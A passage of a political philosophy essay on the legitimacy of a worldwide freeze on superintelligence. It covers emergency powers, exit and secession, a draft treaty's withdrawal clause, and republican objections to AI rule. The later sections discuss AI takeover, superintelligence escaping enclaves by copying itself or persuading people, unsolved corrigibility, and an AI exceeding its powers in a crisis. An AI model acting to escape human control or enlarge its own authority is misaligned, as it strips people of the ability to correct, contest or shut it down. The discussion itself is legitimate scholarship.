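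With AI, both sides can also appeal to safety. A government that froze superintelligence would be protecting people from extinction, and one that kept developing it might say it was protecting them from cancer.

Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2024) that specialists can't settle such disputes alone. Experts disagree strongly about the risks from AI, and their estimates depend partly on what they value. Someone who hopes technology will free people from ageing sees a long delay as a disaster, while someone content with human life as it is may not. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. Cremer and Kemp object that such a number looks scientific though nobody can check it, and that the media have reported it as the chance of extinction alone.

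They want ordinary citizens to deliberate about which risks to take and to approve the resulting policies. They argue that diverse groups often solve problems better than uniform groups of abler individuals, and that people who would bear a risk have good reason to be careful with it. In response to similar arguments, Porter and Gibbons say that large groups outperform experts only if their members are competent enough, and that the evidence suggests most voters aren't. Both sides could be partly right. Citizens may be poor judges of how likely an AI system is to escape control, but still be the right people to decide how much of that risk to accept.

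Cremer and Kemp complain that scholars of existential risk dismiss bans and moratoriums too quickly. They cite a 1976 convention against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed research on the technology. But they object to using emergency rule and mass surveillance to impose a freeze. A person can therefore want superintelligence stopped and still deny that a small group has the right to stop it by decree.

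### Emergencies that don't end

Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace criticized arguments like Mittiga's in a *Journal of Democracy* essay. According to Mittiga's reply, *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (2025), they consider emergency powers inherently dangerous and suitable only for threats that are urgent, dangerous, sudden and temporary. In their view, climate change is urgent and dangerous but neither sudden nor temporary, so legislatures have time to make ordinary laws.

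Mittiga agrees that the powers are dangerous and that only necessity can justify them, but denies that an emergency has to be sudden or short. He thinks it would clearly be an emergency if scientists found an asteroid that would probably hit the Earth by the end of the century, and countries could deflect it only by starting now and working together for decades. He also says there are options besides Western governments as they are and authoritarian ones, and proposes citizens' assemblies, ideally chosen by lot, with legal authority over climate policy.

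The asteroid example shows that an emergency can be long, but superintelligence differs from an asteroid in ways that matter for a freeze. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, while the danger from superintelligence is harder to predict. Superintelligence also has potential benefits, such as curing diseases, that a freeze would delay. The asteroid emergency ends once the asteroid has missed, but no one can say when superintelligence will stop being dangerous, and the knowledge of how to build it would outlast any freeze.

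Governments have often kept emergency powers for a long time. Cremer and Kemp note that the United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that it became a basis for the country's present surveillance system. Fear of sudden nuclear war also led the country to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the disaster's severity and size. This is weak evidence that the powers caused the deaths, since governments may use more of them when things are going badly in ways the study didn't measure.

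Other emergency powers have ended. Habeas corpus returned after the Civil War, and democracies lifted their pandemic lockdowns. In those cases people could see that the danger had passed, because the Confederacy had surrendered or the hospitals had emptied. If a freeze works, no catastrophe occurs, but people would see the same thing if there had never been any danger. An agency that wanted to keep its powers could always say that the absence of a catastrophe proved the freeze was needed.

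Bostrom adds a reason to create such powers early. A worldwide surveillance system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this too would make oppression more likely. Building it early would also mean justifying it by an emergency that had not yet happened.

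### Smaller dangers and longer freezes

The argument from safety is most convincing when disaster is likely and imminent. Brinkmann compares Mittiga's reasoning to a doctor's warning. You should change how you live if you will otherwise die soon, but if you will only be less healthy, you may reasonably decide that some pleasures are worth the harm to your health. Likewise, if superintelligence had an even chance of killing everyone within two years, few people would insist on waiting for a referendum. If the chance were 1 per cent over thirty years, a government would have time to hold several, and the claim that safety comes before everything else would be much harder to defend.

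A longer freeze also gives the enforcers more time to abuse their power. Suppose a freeze eliminates a risk of extinction, but each year there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the enforcement agency becomes a permanent worldwide tyranny as bad as extinction. If the risk of extinction were 30 per cent, the freeze could last about 71 years before the cumulative risk of tyranny matched it. At 10 per cent the limit would be about 21 years, and at 1 per cent about two. If tyranny were only half as bad as extinction, the last two limits would roughly double, to 45 and four years.

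These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of tyranny. They also leave out patients who die waiting, and counting them would shorten every limit. But they show why a person could accept a two-year emergency freeze but reject a fifty-year one, even with the same forecast about superintelligence. If limits on the agency's power cut the yearly chance of tyranny to 0.05 per cent, each freeze could last about ten times as long.

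### Limits on an emergency freeze

Mittiga would allow authoritarian measures only if no other option could deal with the crisis quickly enough and at the necessary scale, if the measures had a reasonable chance of success, and if they went no further than the crisis required. The first condition would require a coalition imposing a freeze to seek agreement wherever there is time to get it. A coalition that coerced a government willing to negotiate would fail it.

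The requirement of a reasonable chance of success especially protects weak states. Forcing Kenya or Brazil to stop would achieve little while American and Chinese companies carried on, so an emergency can't justify coercing only the countries that are easy to coerce. Proportionality is another reason to doubt that a ban on teaching or publishing research would be justified.

Mittiga also argues that a government may not claim emergency powers against a threat it is causing itself. He thinks Chile's government had no right to declare martial law in 2019 against protests that its own violent policing had inflamed. By the same reasoning, a great power could not claim emergency powers to impose a freeze on everyone else while its own military went on developing superintelligence.

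Buchanan and Keohane's minimum standard of human rights would apply even in an emergency. Bostrom mentions a policy of locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. Such a policy could imprison up to 99 innocent people for each guilty one. He thinks the public might support something like it after a few cities had been destroyed, but it would still violate the prisoners' rights.

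Finally, someone other than the enforcers has to decide when the emergency begins and ends. Mittiga cites the Roman Republic, where the Senate regularly reviewed a dictator's powers and decided whether to renew them. The world has no equivalent, because a single permanent member can veto a Security Council decision and the General Assembly gives tiny states the same vote as large ones. States would have to create a better body before the emergency, when those that expected to be outvoted could still refuse to join.

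## Could dissenters have a right to leave?

People who lose a vote, or expect to, can sometimes go somewhere else. An exit right is a right to escape a rule by moving, withdrawing from a treaty or seceding. A freeze would be much easier to defend if dissenters had this right.

One reason is that staying is evidence of consent only if a person could have left, which is why Hume's man on the ship had agreed to nothing. Voting doesn't show consent either if the voter can't opt out of the result. In *A Theory of Secession*, the philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman compares such a voter to a captive who tells her abductor that she would rather be shot than stabbed. She has expressed a preference, but she hasn't consented to being shot. On this view, a world referendum on a freeze would not bind even the people who voted for it. Wellman still thinks states may coerce people without their consent,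 because they couldn't keep the peace otherwise, and supporters of a freeze could argue in the same way.

Exit also protects minorities and restrains rulers. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit (taking your business elsewhere) from voice (staying and complaining). In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), he describes the Nambikuara of central Brazil, whose families leave a chief who demands too much or finds too little food, and join another band. In eighteenth-century Europe, Montesquieu and Adam Smith welcomed merchants' ability to move their money abroad because it discouraged arbitrary taxes. The law professor Charles Fried credits the French liberal Benjamin Constant with observing that a dissident whose wealth was in money instead of land could slip over the border with it.

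An AI engineer's most valuable property is her knowledge, but under a worldwide freeze, moving to another country would not free her to use it. This might have some political benefit, since Hirschman thought that people who can easily leave put less effort into changing things. Engineers with nowhere to go might therefore campaign harder for repeal. But he later found that leaving and protesting could also reinforce each other, as in East Germany in 1989, when the flight of thousands encouraged those who remained to demonstrate.

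### Communities that people may leave

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines a framework in which people may found any kind of community and leave any they dislike. He thinks a state may not ban private business, but a community may, because people who object to the ban can live elsewhere. The community doesn't have to exempt those who stay.

On this view, thousands of towns could each ban AI research without wronging the engineers who moved away. But if every town did so, the bans would amount to a worldwide freeze and the engineers would have nowhere to go. This lack of an exit is a strong objection to freezing a harmless technology, but a weaker one to freezing a dangerous technology, because Nozick's framework also includes an authority that stops communities from attacking one another. A town whose laboratory was likely to kill its neighbours could hardly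 object if that authority intervened.

Chandran Kukathas goes further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He describes a free society as something like a group of islands, each with its own authority, where dissenters may leave but have no right to make the others change. He holds that a person can lose a great deal by leaving and still be just as free to leave. Critics find this hard to accept in cases such as that of a girl whose community kept her out of school. But even Kukathas wrote in 1992 that a substantial freedom to leave depends on a wider society that is open to people who want to join it. Under a worldwide freeze, an engineer who wanted to continue her work would have no such society to join. Kukathas's argument for tolerance also works best when communities mostly leave one another alone, and it gives little support to a community that might destroy the others.

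### Nowhere else to go

In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin bases a case against world government on people's ability to leave a government they dislike. He calls moving to a place with better policies "foot voting" and thinks it is in some ways better than voting in elections. A single ballot almost never changes the result, so most voters have little reason to study the issues. People choosing where to live have good reason to research their options because their decision determines where they end up.

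A bad world government would leave people nowhere to move. It would also have no rivals that could overthrow it or show its subjects a better way to live. Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Its chance of becoming one within a century would be 63 per cent. Somin gives 37 per cent, which is its chance of remaining a democracy, so his argument is stronger than he realizes.

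A freeze agency wouldn't be a world government. People could still move to another country for its taxes, schools or religion, and would lose foot voting only on the frozen technology. Somin extends his warning to powerful global institutions short of a world state, because they might grow into one. He would prefer cooperation among a few major powers. He may be right about climate change, since a few large economies produce most greenhouse gases and other countries could do as they liked without ruining the result. With superintelligence, a single free rider might cause the disaster, so the major powers would have to bind everyone else too.

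People can't escape continued development by moving, either. A farmer who is afraid of superintelligence would be within its reach in any country. The loss of foot voting therefore counts against a freeze only if escaping coercion matters more than escaping danger.

Kant opposed a world monarchy for a different reason. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a world monarchy would crush whatever was good in people and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred separate states, even at the risk of war between them. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he proposed a congress of states that its members could dissolve at any time, unlike the American union, which he took to be permanent. Such a congress would probably be too weak to maintain a freeze. His fear of despotism seems exaggerated for an agency with a single task,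 but less so if that agency can search any laboratory and order air strikes.

### Seceding to build superintelligence

If moving doesn't help, dissenters might try to secede. Suppose the United States joined a freeze on superintelligence, and 60 per cent of Californians voted to secede so that their companies could keep developing it.

Allen Buchanan would probably deny that dissenters had a right to secede. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession*, he treats secession without the state's agreement as a last resort against serious injustice. The injustices he lists are large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and a state's persistent violation of an agreement to let a region govern itself. Some Californians would lose their jobs under a ban on large AI training runs, but they could still speak, vote and worship as they liked. A patient might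 say that the ban violated her right to life by delaying a cure, but that claim is weak while nobody has invented the cure.

California's claim to leave would be stronger if the government imprisoned large numbers of researchers for publishing their work, or if the freeze overrode a guarantee that California could set its own research policy. Even then, a right to escape an oppressive government wouldn't automatically include a right to build superintelligence.

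Other theories allow secession without an injustice. Harry Beran held that any territorially concentrated group that wants to secede should be allowed to if this is "morally and practically possible", as Graíño Ferrer and Kühn report in *Democracy, Free Association and Boundary Delimitation*. In *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?* (2006), Webb traces this to Beran's belief that only people's own consent can make them members of an association, including a state. Since individuals can't each take a piece of the country with them, Beran lets local majorities decide, and a smaller community's wishes override those of the larger one around it.

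California could therefore leave the United States, and a Californian county that disagreed could vote to stay. On most issues, that option would help protect the 40 per cent of Californians, nearly 16 million people, who might oppose secession. But a county that stayed would be just as exposed to Californian superintelligence as one that left. Beran could reply that secession for this purpose isn't morally possible, but he would need to show that the danger was serious enough to rule it out.

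Wellman's theory gives any group a right to secede if both the new state and the one it leaves could perform the essential functions of a state, such as keeping the peace. He compares this to no-fault divorce. California seems to qualify, because its economy is larger than most countries' and the rest of the United States could manage without it. But if a technology developed in California killed everyone, neither state could keep the peace. According to Webb, Wellman also holds that preventing harm can override freedom of association. So his theory might deny California a right to secede if the danger were great enough.

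The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that existing theories of secession take too little account of risk. Norway left Sweden peacefully in 1905, and it would have been unreasonable to make the Norwegians prove they were oppressed. Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia in the early 1990s set off a war. A full right to secede obliges others not to interfere, and the encyclopedia doubts they have this obligation when a secession is likely to cause large-scale violence. The same reasoning applies to a secession likely to cause extinction. But if the engineers who think the danger is overblown are right, California's case is more like Norway's.

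Weltman argues in *A Cosmopolitan Instrumentalist Theory of Secession* that a group may secede only if the world would become more just as a result. Effects on outsiders therefore count, but they don't necessarily favour the freeze. If superintelligence would cure diseases in poor countries, Californians might even have a duty to secede and build it.

Governments have already treated the right to leave as separate from any right to take a dangerous technology along. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus became independent with thousands of Soviet nuclear warheads on their territory. Other governments recognized the new states but pressed them to give up the weapons, and by the end of 1996 all the warheads were in Russia. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014, which is likely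 to make the next seceding region less willing to disarm.

### Leaving the treaty but not the rule

A government that has joined a freeze can withdraw without seceding if the treaty allows it. Article X of the NPT lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party judges this for itself, though it must tell the other parties and the Security Council what the events are. Such clauses can help a treaty get started. Allen Buchanan has made a similar point about political unions, which some members might not risk joining without a way out.

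North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, and suspended the withdrawal three months later, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and said its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Many governments doubted that this was valid, and the parties have never settled whether North Korea is still a member.

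North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Five days later the Security Council passed Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea return to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. So even if its withdrawal from the treaty was valid, North Korea was still bound by the Council's orders. It has built dozens of warheads despite the sanctions.

Scher and colleagues cite this case in support of Article XV of their draft agreement on superintelligence. The article borrows the NPT's language about supreme interests but requires 12 months' notice. During those months, the departing state must help the others ensure that it cannot develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or move them to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves. After it leaves, other states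 may still attack it under Article XII if there is credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that the conditions on leaving go beyond the withdrawal clauses they could readily find in earlier treaties.

Article XV of the draft treaty gives states a right to leave. At least on paper, a state that left would no longer have to admit inspectors to suspected sites up to 20 times a year or punish its researchers for teaching forbidden subjects. It could also treat an attack as aggression, which parties promise not to do. But it would still be bound by the ban on building superintelligence, which is probably the main reason it would want to leave.

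Supporters can defend this by saying that a country that leaves a treaty on a shared river doesn't gain a right to poison the water. If building superintelligence endangers everyone, no state had a right to build it before the treaty, and no state gains one by leaving. This is a good defence if the danger is real. But it means supporters can't cite Article XV as proof that the remaining states consent to the freeze, since the freeze would still bind those states if they left.

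The clause also takes more from a departing state than the freeze does. Parties may keep using existing AI systems in monitored data centres, but a state that leaves must give up the data centres. Its hospitals and companies could lose AI services that are legal everywhere else. Scher and colleagues want barriers to withdrawal because one departure might lead to others. A fairer clause would let a departing state keep its chips for permitted uses if it still admitted inspectors, and would require it to give up the chips only if it refused.

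Some countries would have to give up much more than others to leave. Tuvalu has no large data centres to surrender. South Korea, which depends heavily on chip exports, might have to dismantle much of its most important industry. The United States would have to put its chips beyond its own control, with China's approval, and would almost certainly refuse. It could probably leave and keep its chips anyway, since nobody could safely use force against a nuclear power. In practice, Article XV would restrain South Korea much more than the United States or China, the two countries most capable of building superintelligence.

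Scher and colleagues mention ways to make withdrawal harder. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. Alternatively, chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Either arrangement would restrain the great powers more effectively, but licensing would give the governments that controlled the licences new power over everyone else.

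### Where enclaves could work

For some technologies, dissenters can escape a ban by moving to another country. Britain licenses research on cloned human embryos, while Germany forbids it. British laboratories pose no physical danger to Germans who object to the research, and German scientists who want to do it can move to Britain. A worldwide ban would remove that choice without making anyone in Germany safer.

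Próspera, a semi-autonomous zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, has hosted trials of experimental gene therapies. Adults who travel there for treatment mostly endanger themselves, so an enclave like it could give desperate patients a way out of a freeze on such treatments. But an enclave depends on its host country's permission, and Honduras's supreme court ruled in 2024 that zones of this kind were unconstitutional.

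An enclave is much harder to justify if its accidents could spread. An engineered virus could escape, as could a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild species. Even an enclave that contained its experiments perfectly might publish a method that made a dangerous weapon easy to build elsewhere. A superintelligence could cause harm over the internet without leaving its data centre, or copy itself to another one. People would disagree about which technologies pose such risks, and a freeze agency might be tempted to call every danger global.

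Moving somewhere remote would reduce some of these dangers. A deadly microbe in a laboratory on the Moon would threaten few people on Earth if nothing came back. But distance would do little to stop a superintelligence that could write malicious software or persuade people to help it. Its radio signals would reach Earth in about 1.3 seconds from the Moon and in 3 to 22 minutes from Mars.

Settlers wouldn't escape the law either. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to authorize and supervise what their companies and citizens do in space. At sea, a ship is normally under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. A colony could declare independence, but if it did so to build superintelligence, it would face the same objections as California.

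Dissenters would still have some partial exits. Under MIRI's draft, enthusiasts could still train small models without permission. Researchers could also get help leaving the forbidden field. A centre established in 1994 gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, and a similar programme might suit many of the roughly 5,000 researchers whom Scher and colleagues count at leading AI companies. It would do less for an engineer who believes she is giving up the most valuable work in the world.

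### Voice in place of exit

People who lose a vote in a democracy can usually hope to win the next one or, failing that, to leave. If a freeze makes leaving impossible, dissenters have a claim to more influence than losing voters normally get. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Anna Stilz argues that a minority's persistent alienation "deserves an institutional response". She usually has in mind self-government within the state. That would defeat a freeze, so dissenters would instead need influence over how the freeze is run and when it ends.

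That influence has to be backed by pressure or rules. Hirschman pointed out that a company listens more carefully to complaints when its customers can go elsewhere. An agency whose subjects can't leave has less reason to listen, unless its rules require it to.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, gives dissenters few ways to object. A party may complain about another party, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and respond within five days. If this doesn't resolve the complaint, it goes to the Executive Council, which at first consists of the two most powerful members. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a model for the draft, also lets parties take a dispute to the International Court of Justice by mutual agreement, but the draft does not. All parties may attend a review conference every three years, but the conference cannot change the treaty. Individuals and states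 outside the treaty have no complaints procedure.

Guaranteed representation would be an improvement. The committee that runs the Montreal Protocol's fund has seven members from richer countries and seven from developing ones, so neither group can outvote the other. A freeze agency could reserve seats for states that had opposed the freeze, and let them see the evidence, call a vote and publish a dissenting report. They couldn't have a veto over keeping the freeze, because they could then end it on their own. But reserved seats for states wouldn't help dissenters whose governments supported the freeze, so patients' groups and sceptical scientists would need seats as well.

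Dissenters must also be free to campaign for repeal. They could still make general arguments about liberty or medicine, but the best evidence that a system is safe might come from research that the freeze forbids. Scher and colleagues cite an American precedent for restricting research, the "born secret" doctrine, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it unless officials release it. In 1979 the American government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The author wanted to show that secrecy was preventing public debate. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the doctrine.

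Under similar rules, critics of a freeze might have to break the law to prove they were right. They could instead submit sensitive evidence confidentially to independent reviewers whom the enforcing governments could not choose or dismiss. The reviewers could examine individual cases and also decide at fixed intervals whether the danger still justified the freeze.

The UN has some experience with such reviews. From 1999 the Security Council required states to freeze the assets of people it linked to the Taliban, and later to al-Qaeda, but gave those people no independent body to appeal to. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's measures against one of them, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, because he had not been given a proper chance to defend himself. The Council created an independent ombudsperson the next year. Since 2011, when the ombudsperson recommends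 removing someone from the al-Qaeda list, the removal takes effect unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the full Council. An agency overseeing a technology freeze could adopt the same rule for laboratories and researchers. It would then need broad agreement to overrule a reviewer who found their work harmless.

Changing the freeze through political participation will often take too long. A patient with two years to live doesn't have the decades that a thirty-year-old engineer has to campaign for repeal. She would benefit more from a quick way to get a medical research project exempted than from a seat on any council.

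## How does a coerced dissenter's position compare with human life under AI rule?

Many supporters of a freeze on superintelligence want to prevent AI rule, in which humans survive but an AI system holds final power over what they may do. Opponents can answer that a freeze would put dissenters in much the same position. An engineer who wanted to build superintelligence would live under a power that she rejected, could not outvote and could not escape by moving.

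How similar the two positions are depends on the freeze and the AI. Voters might adopt a freeze, or a few powerful governments might impose one. A ruling AI might care about people, or be indifferent and let them live because killing them would gain it nothing. The table assumes that a freeze adopted by vote comes up for regular renewal, and that people can't overpower or switch off either AI.

| | Dissenter, freeze adopted by vote | Dissenter, freeze imposed by a few powers | Humans under a benevolent AI | Humans under an indifferent AI |
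|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the decision | An equal vote, on the losing side | None, except for voters in the imposing countries | None, though the AI may ask what people want | None |
| Reasons they can understand | Yes | Usually, unless governments keep the evidence secret | Perhaps simplified ones that nobody can check | Probably none |
| Power to contest | Elections, courts and protest | Protest and diplomacy | Whatever the AI allows | None |
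| Chance of reversal | Real, but perhaps slow | Uncertain | Only if the AI agrees | Almost none |
| Equal standing | Equal to other voters | Below citizens of the imposing countries | Equal to each other, below the AI | Equal to each other, beneath the AI's notice |
| How well their interests are served | Well if the danger is real, badly for some patients | Much the same, with less protection for weak countries | Possibly very well | By accident, and only until they are in the way |

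The outvoted dissenter is better off than people under a benevolent AI in every respect except, possibly, how well her interests are served, and there she could be much worse off. A patient who dies during a freeze might have lived for centuries under a benevolent AI, and having had a vote would be little comfort to her.

A dissenter under an imposed freeze has very little say in it. If the two governments on the Executive Council in MIRI's proposed treaty enforced its limits against Kenya, a researcher in Nairobi would have no share in the decision. She would have less power than an American voter, who could at least help replace one of those governments. But she could read the treaty and point out its mistakes, and the people running it would eventually retire, die or quarrel.

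An indifferent AI could harm people without being cruel. It might ignore them for decades and then cover their farmland with solar panels, much as a road builder flattens an anthill.

Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go would probably choose the benevolent AI over the freeze. A person who prefers the freeze has to care about who is in charge as well.

### Why a kind master still dominates

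The republican tradition, which runs from ancient Rome to the American revolutionaries, holds that a free person has no master. In the seventeenth century Algernon Sidney wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world". The philosopher Philip Pettit agrees in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019). A slave with an indulgent owner may do as he likes, but only while the owner allows it. Pettit regards anyone living under a benevolent dictator as a lucky slave.

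He calls this condition domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will and that you cannot check. The master dominates even if he never interferes by giving an order. Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* that a state can also interfere with people, even coerce them, without dominating them if they share equally in controlling it. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes this kind of control as "antipower", a power that people hold in return over those who govern their lives.

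Pettit illustrates the idea with the American colonies. In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act after the colonists complained, but also declared that it had full power to make laws binding them, which particularly enraged them. If a two-country council dropped a rule after Brazil complained, Brazil would be in a similar position, because the council could bring the rule back whenever it chose.

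For Pettit, virtuous rulers would not solve the problem. They can become corrupt or have moments of weakness, so their subjects would still depend on their goodwill. A virtuous ruler would stay kind when it became inconvenient, whereas a merely benevolent one may be kind for a passing reason, such as wanting historians to praise him.

On this account, losing a vote on a freeze does not by itself subject the engineer to domination. Pettit wants to protect choices that each person can make without harming others. If the danger is real, building superintelligence isn't one of them, though publishing an article about it usually is.

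Pettit also has a "tough-luck test" for whether the losers have reason to resent a decision. They don't if they can put their loss down to bad luck instead of a hostile or indifferent will (Colorado State University lecture handout, 2025). They can do so if the system forces the government to take account of rival claims, including theirs, in every decision. A freeze might pass if voters had heard from patients and exempted as much medical research as they safely could, but it would fail if the majority hadn't cared. However, the test doesn't measure how much anyone loses, and a dying patient may reasonably find bad luck an inadequate justification.

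Pettit thinks people who oppose a legitimate state's laws should do so within the system. That includes civil disobedience, in which protesters openly break a law and accept the punishment. The engineer could block the road to the freeze agency's headquarters on those terms, but building a superintelligence would hardly count as civil disobedience. People may try to replace an illegitimate regime if the consequences are acceptable. Dissenters under an imposed freeze might therefore be entitled to try to bring down the council, and humans under an AI would have the same right, though they could not hope to use it.

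### Could a machine be a safe master?

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if computers took control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and with luck might be kept as pets. Robert Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) applies Pettit's theory to this future and argues that people would still be pets even if the computers treated them kindly.

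Sparrow argues that people would not be free even under an AI that asked them what they wanted and then did it, because freedom requires power to be "hostage to reason". A government must listen to its citizens' arguments and lose power if it can't convince them. Their ultimate check is the ability to overthrow it, and they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow also applies what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. He expects that humans would try to please even a friendly AI, as dogs and cats please their owners to get food.

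Sparrow considers this a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence, even if researchers could make it friendly. His argument supports a freeze, but it also implies that others must be able to check the governments imposing it. If a few governments imposed a freeze without such a check, they would dominate most of the world themselves, even though they had prevented a machine from doing so.

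A machine might lack some of the weaknesses that make human rulers unreliable. Pettit briefly considers a robot with no will of its own, designed to do whatever citizens might wish. He rejects it because it couldn't keep the law up to date as technology and people's interests changed. A superintelligence presumably could, but Pettit also points out that people would still have to decide how to establish such a ruler legitimately. Sparrow thinks humans might stay free alongside an AI designed so that it couldn't want to act against them. But he doubts that anyone could build one, and warns that its fixed idea of human interests might come to differ from what humans themselves think their interests are.

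Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this must be bad. Luck argues that Sparrow's objection applies equally to God, yet many people who value freedom would still like God to exist. Luck also imagines that humans become decadent and set out to destroy any alien civilization that might threaten their luxury. In that case, Luck argues, an AI that could stop them would be better than one that couldn't. Luck adds that parents dominate their children too, and that removing this power altogether would make it hard to care for children properly.

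The comparison with parents is weak because children grow up, and until then the state supervises their parents. Luck acknowledges important differences and isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler. The argument would also help defend an imposed freeze, because if an AI may dominate humans to prevent an atrocity, it is hard to see why governments should be forbidden to dominate an engineer to prevent extinction.

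*Automatic Authorities* (2024) agrees with Sparrow. It argues that researchers should aim to prevent anyone from deploying an all-powerful AI, not just to make such an AI share human interests. It compares welcoming one to handing power to "a benevolent but capricious human dictator".

### Does knowing best give anyone the right to rule?

A benevolent AI could claim a right to rule on the grounds that it knows better than humans what to do. The philosopher David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls this reasoning the expert/boss fallacy. Knowing what should be done does not by itself give someone the right to be in charge. Similarly, the car mechanic in Allen Buchanan's example has no right to force her advice on you, even though she is the expert.

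Estlund thinks a justification for coercing people must be acceptable from every qualified point of view. A point of view can be mistaken and still qualify, but not if it is crazy or vicious. Even if the Pope knew God's will, Catholic doctrine wouldn't justify coercing atheists. People who doubted an AI's wisdom could reject its rule for a similar reason. An engineer could also reject rule by a panel of safety experts if it were based on their expertise alone.

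He doesn't think a fair procedure is enough either, since tossing a coin is fair and nobody would accept laws made that way. His model is the jury. A jailer must not free a prisoner just because he thinks the jury got it wrong, and the verdict binds him partly because trials find the truth more often than chance would. Similarly, a world vote for a freeze might bind the engineer even if the voters were wrong, provided they had debated the question well and all qualified points of view could accept the procedure. But she could deny that the world has such a procedure yet.

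An AI might eventually build up a record so good that no reasonable person doubted it, which would make Estlund's objection much weaker. In *Authority and Expertise* (2016), Daniel Viehoff gives a reason to think this would be difficult. He argues that expertise gives you a duty to obey only if obeying makes up for your own unreliability, which requires you to be better at identifying the expert than at answering the question yourself.

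You can recognize a good shoemaker without being able to make shoes, because you can feel whether the shoes fit. But you can judge someone's moral record only by your own considered moral views. People who disagree about morality will therefore identify different experts, none of whom will have authority over the whole community.

Whether to freeze technology is partly a moral question, so a dying patient and a healthy thirty-year-old might trust different advisers on it, even if everyone agreed that a superintelligence was better than any human at chemistry or forecasting.

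People might instead obey an AI without knowing why they should, as a child obeys a parent simply because she is the parent. Viehoff thinks this would probably do more harm than good in politics. Rulers can keep the outward signs of authority without the expertise, and people who never knew what justified their obedience can't tell when to stop obeying. That would be especially dangerous with an AI whose goals had changed.

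Viehoff's argument concerns the duty to obey and does not address when a state may use force. He also accepts that voters may prefer experts for offices whose authority does not come from expertise. A freeze agency could employ specialists on those terms, and elected governments could perhaps give an AI a limited job.

Other philosophers distinguish expertise from authority differently. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, defends Raz's service conception against the charge that it confuses the two. The review *Estlund on Epistocracy* offers another reason experts may not be entitled to rule. The way people decide can affect which options they have, and a mediocre choice from good options may be better than the best choice from bad ones. For example, people might make sacrifices for a plan they had voted on but refuse to make them for an AI.

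### Can people check a ruler far more capable than they are?

Rost argues that theories of government have assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, so citizens can follow a ruler's reasons, judge its results and notice abuses of power. Rost's framework makes this assumption explicit by testing an authority on six dimensions and rejecting a proposal if it fails any one of them.

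Rost tests a fairly favourable case of AI authority. A superintelligence would have one limited task, and human institutions would keep all other powers. They could suspend or dissolve its role and would regularly decide whether to renew it. The AI would also at least be trying to do its job.

| Dimension | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can the authority justify its power to the people under it? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
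| Accountability | Can people see what it does, demand an explanation and penalize failure? | Compromised, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
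| Resilience | Can the wider system survive its failure? | Fails, but better institutions might help |

The finding on legitimacy depends on the difference between secret reasoning and reasoning that humans can't understand. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, as long as they were warned about its limitations. Its developer kept the method secret, but anyone could have understood it if it had been disclosed. A superintelligence might show people every step of its reasoning, and they might still be unable to follow it. Rost accepts that if better tools could translate that reasoning, the problem would become one of engineering.

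Rost also finds that a large gap in ability makes several safeguards fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one next time. With a superintelligence, people would struggle to understand its explanations, judge its performance or enforce a penalty against it.

The AI's task might not stay limited either. Legislatures might give it more work because it had done well, or it might exceed its powers in a crisis and get approval afterwards. Even if each step were democratic, people might end up governing very little themselves.

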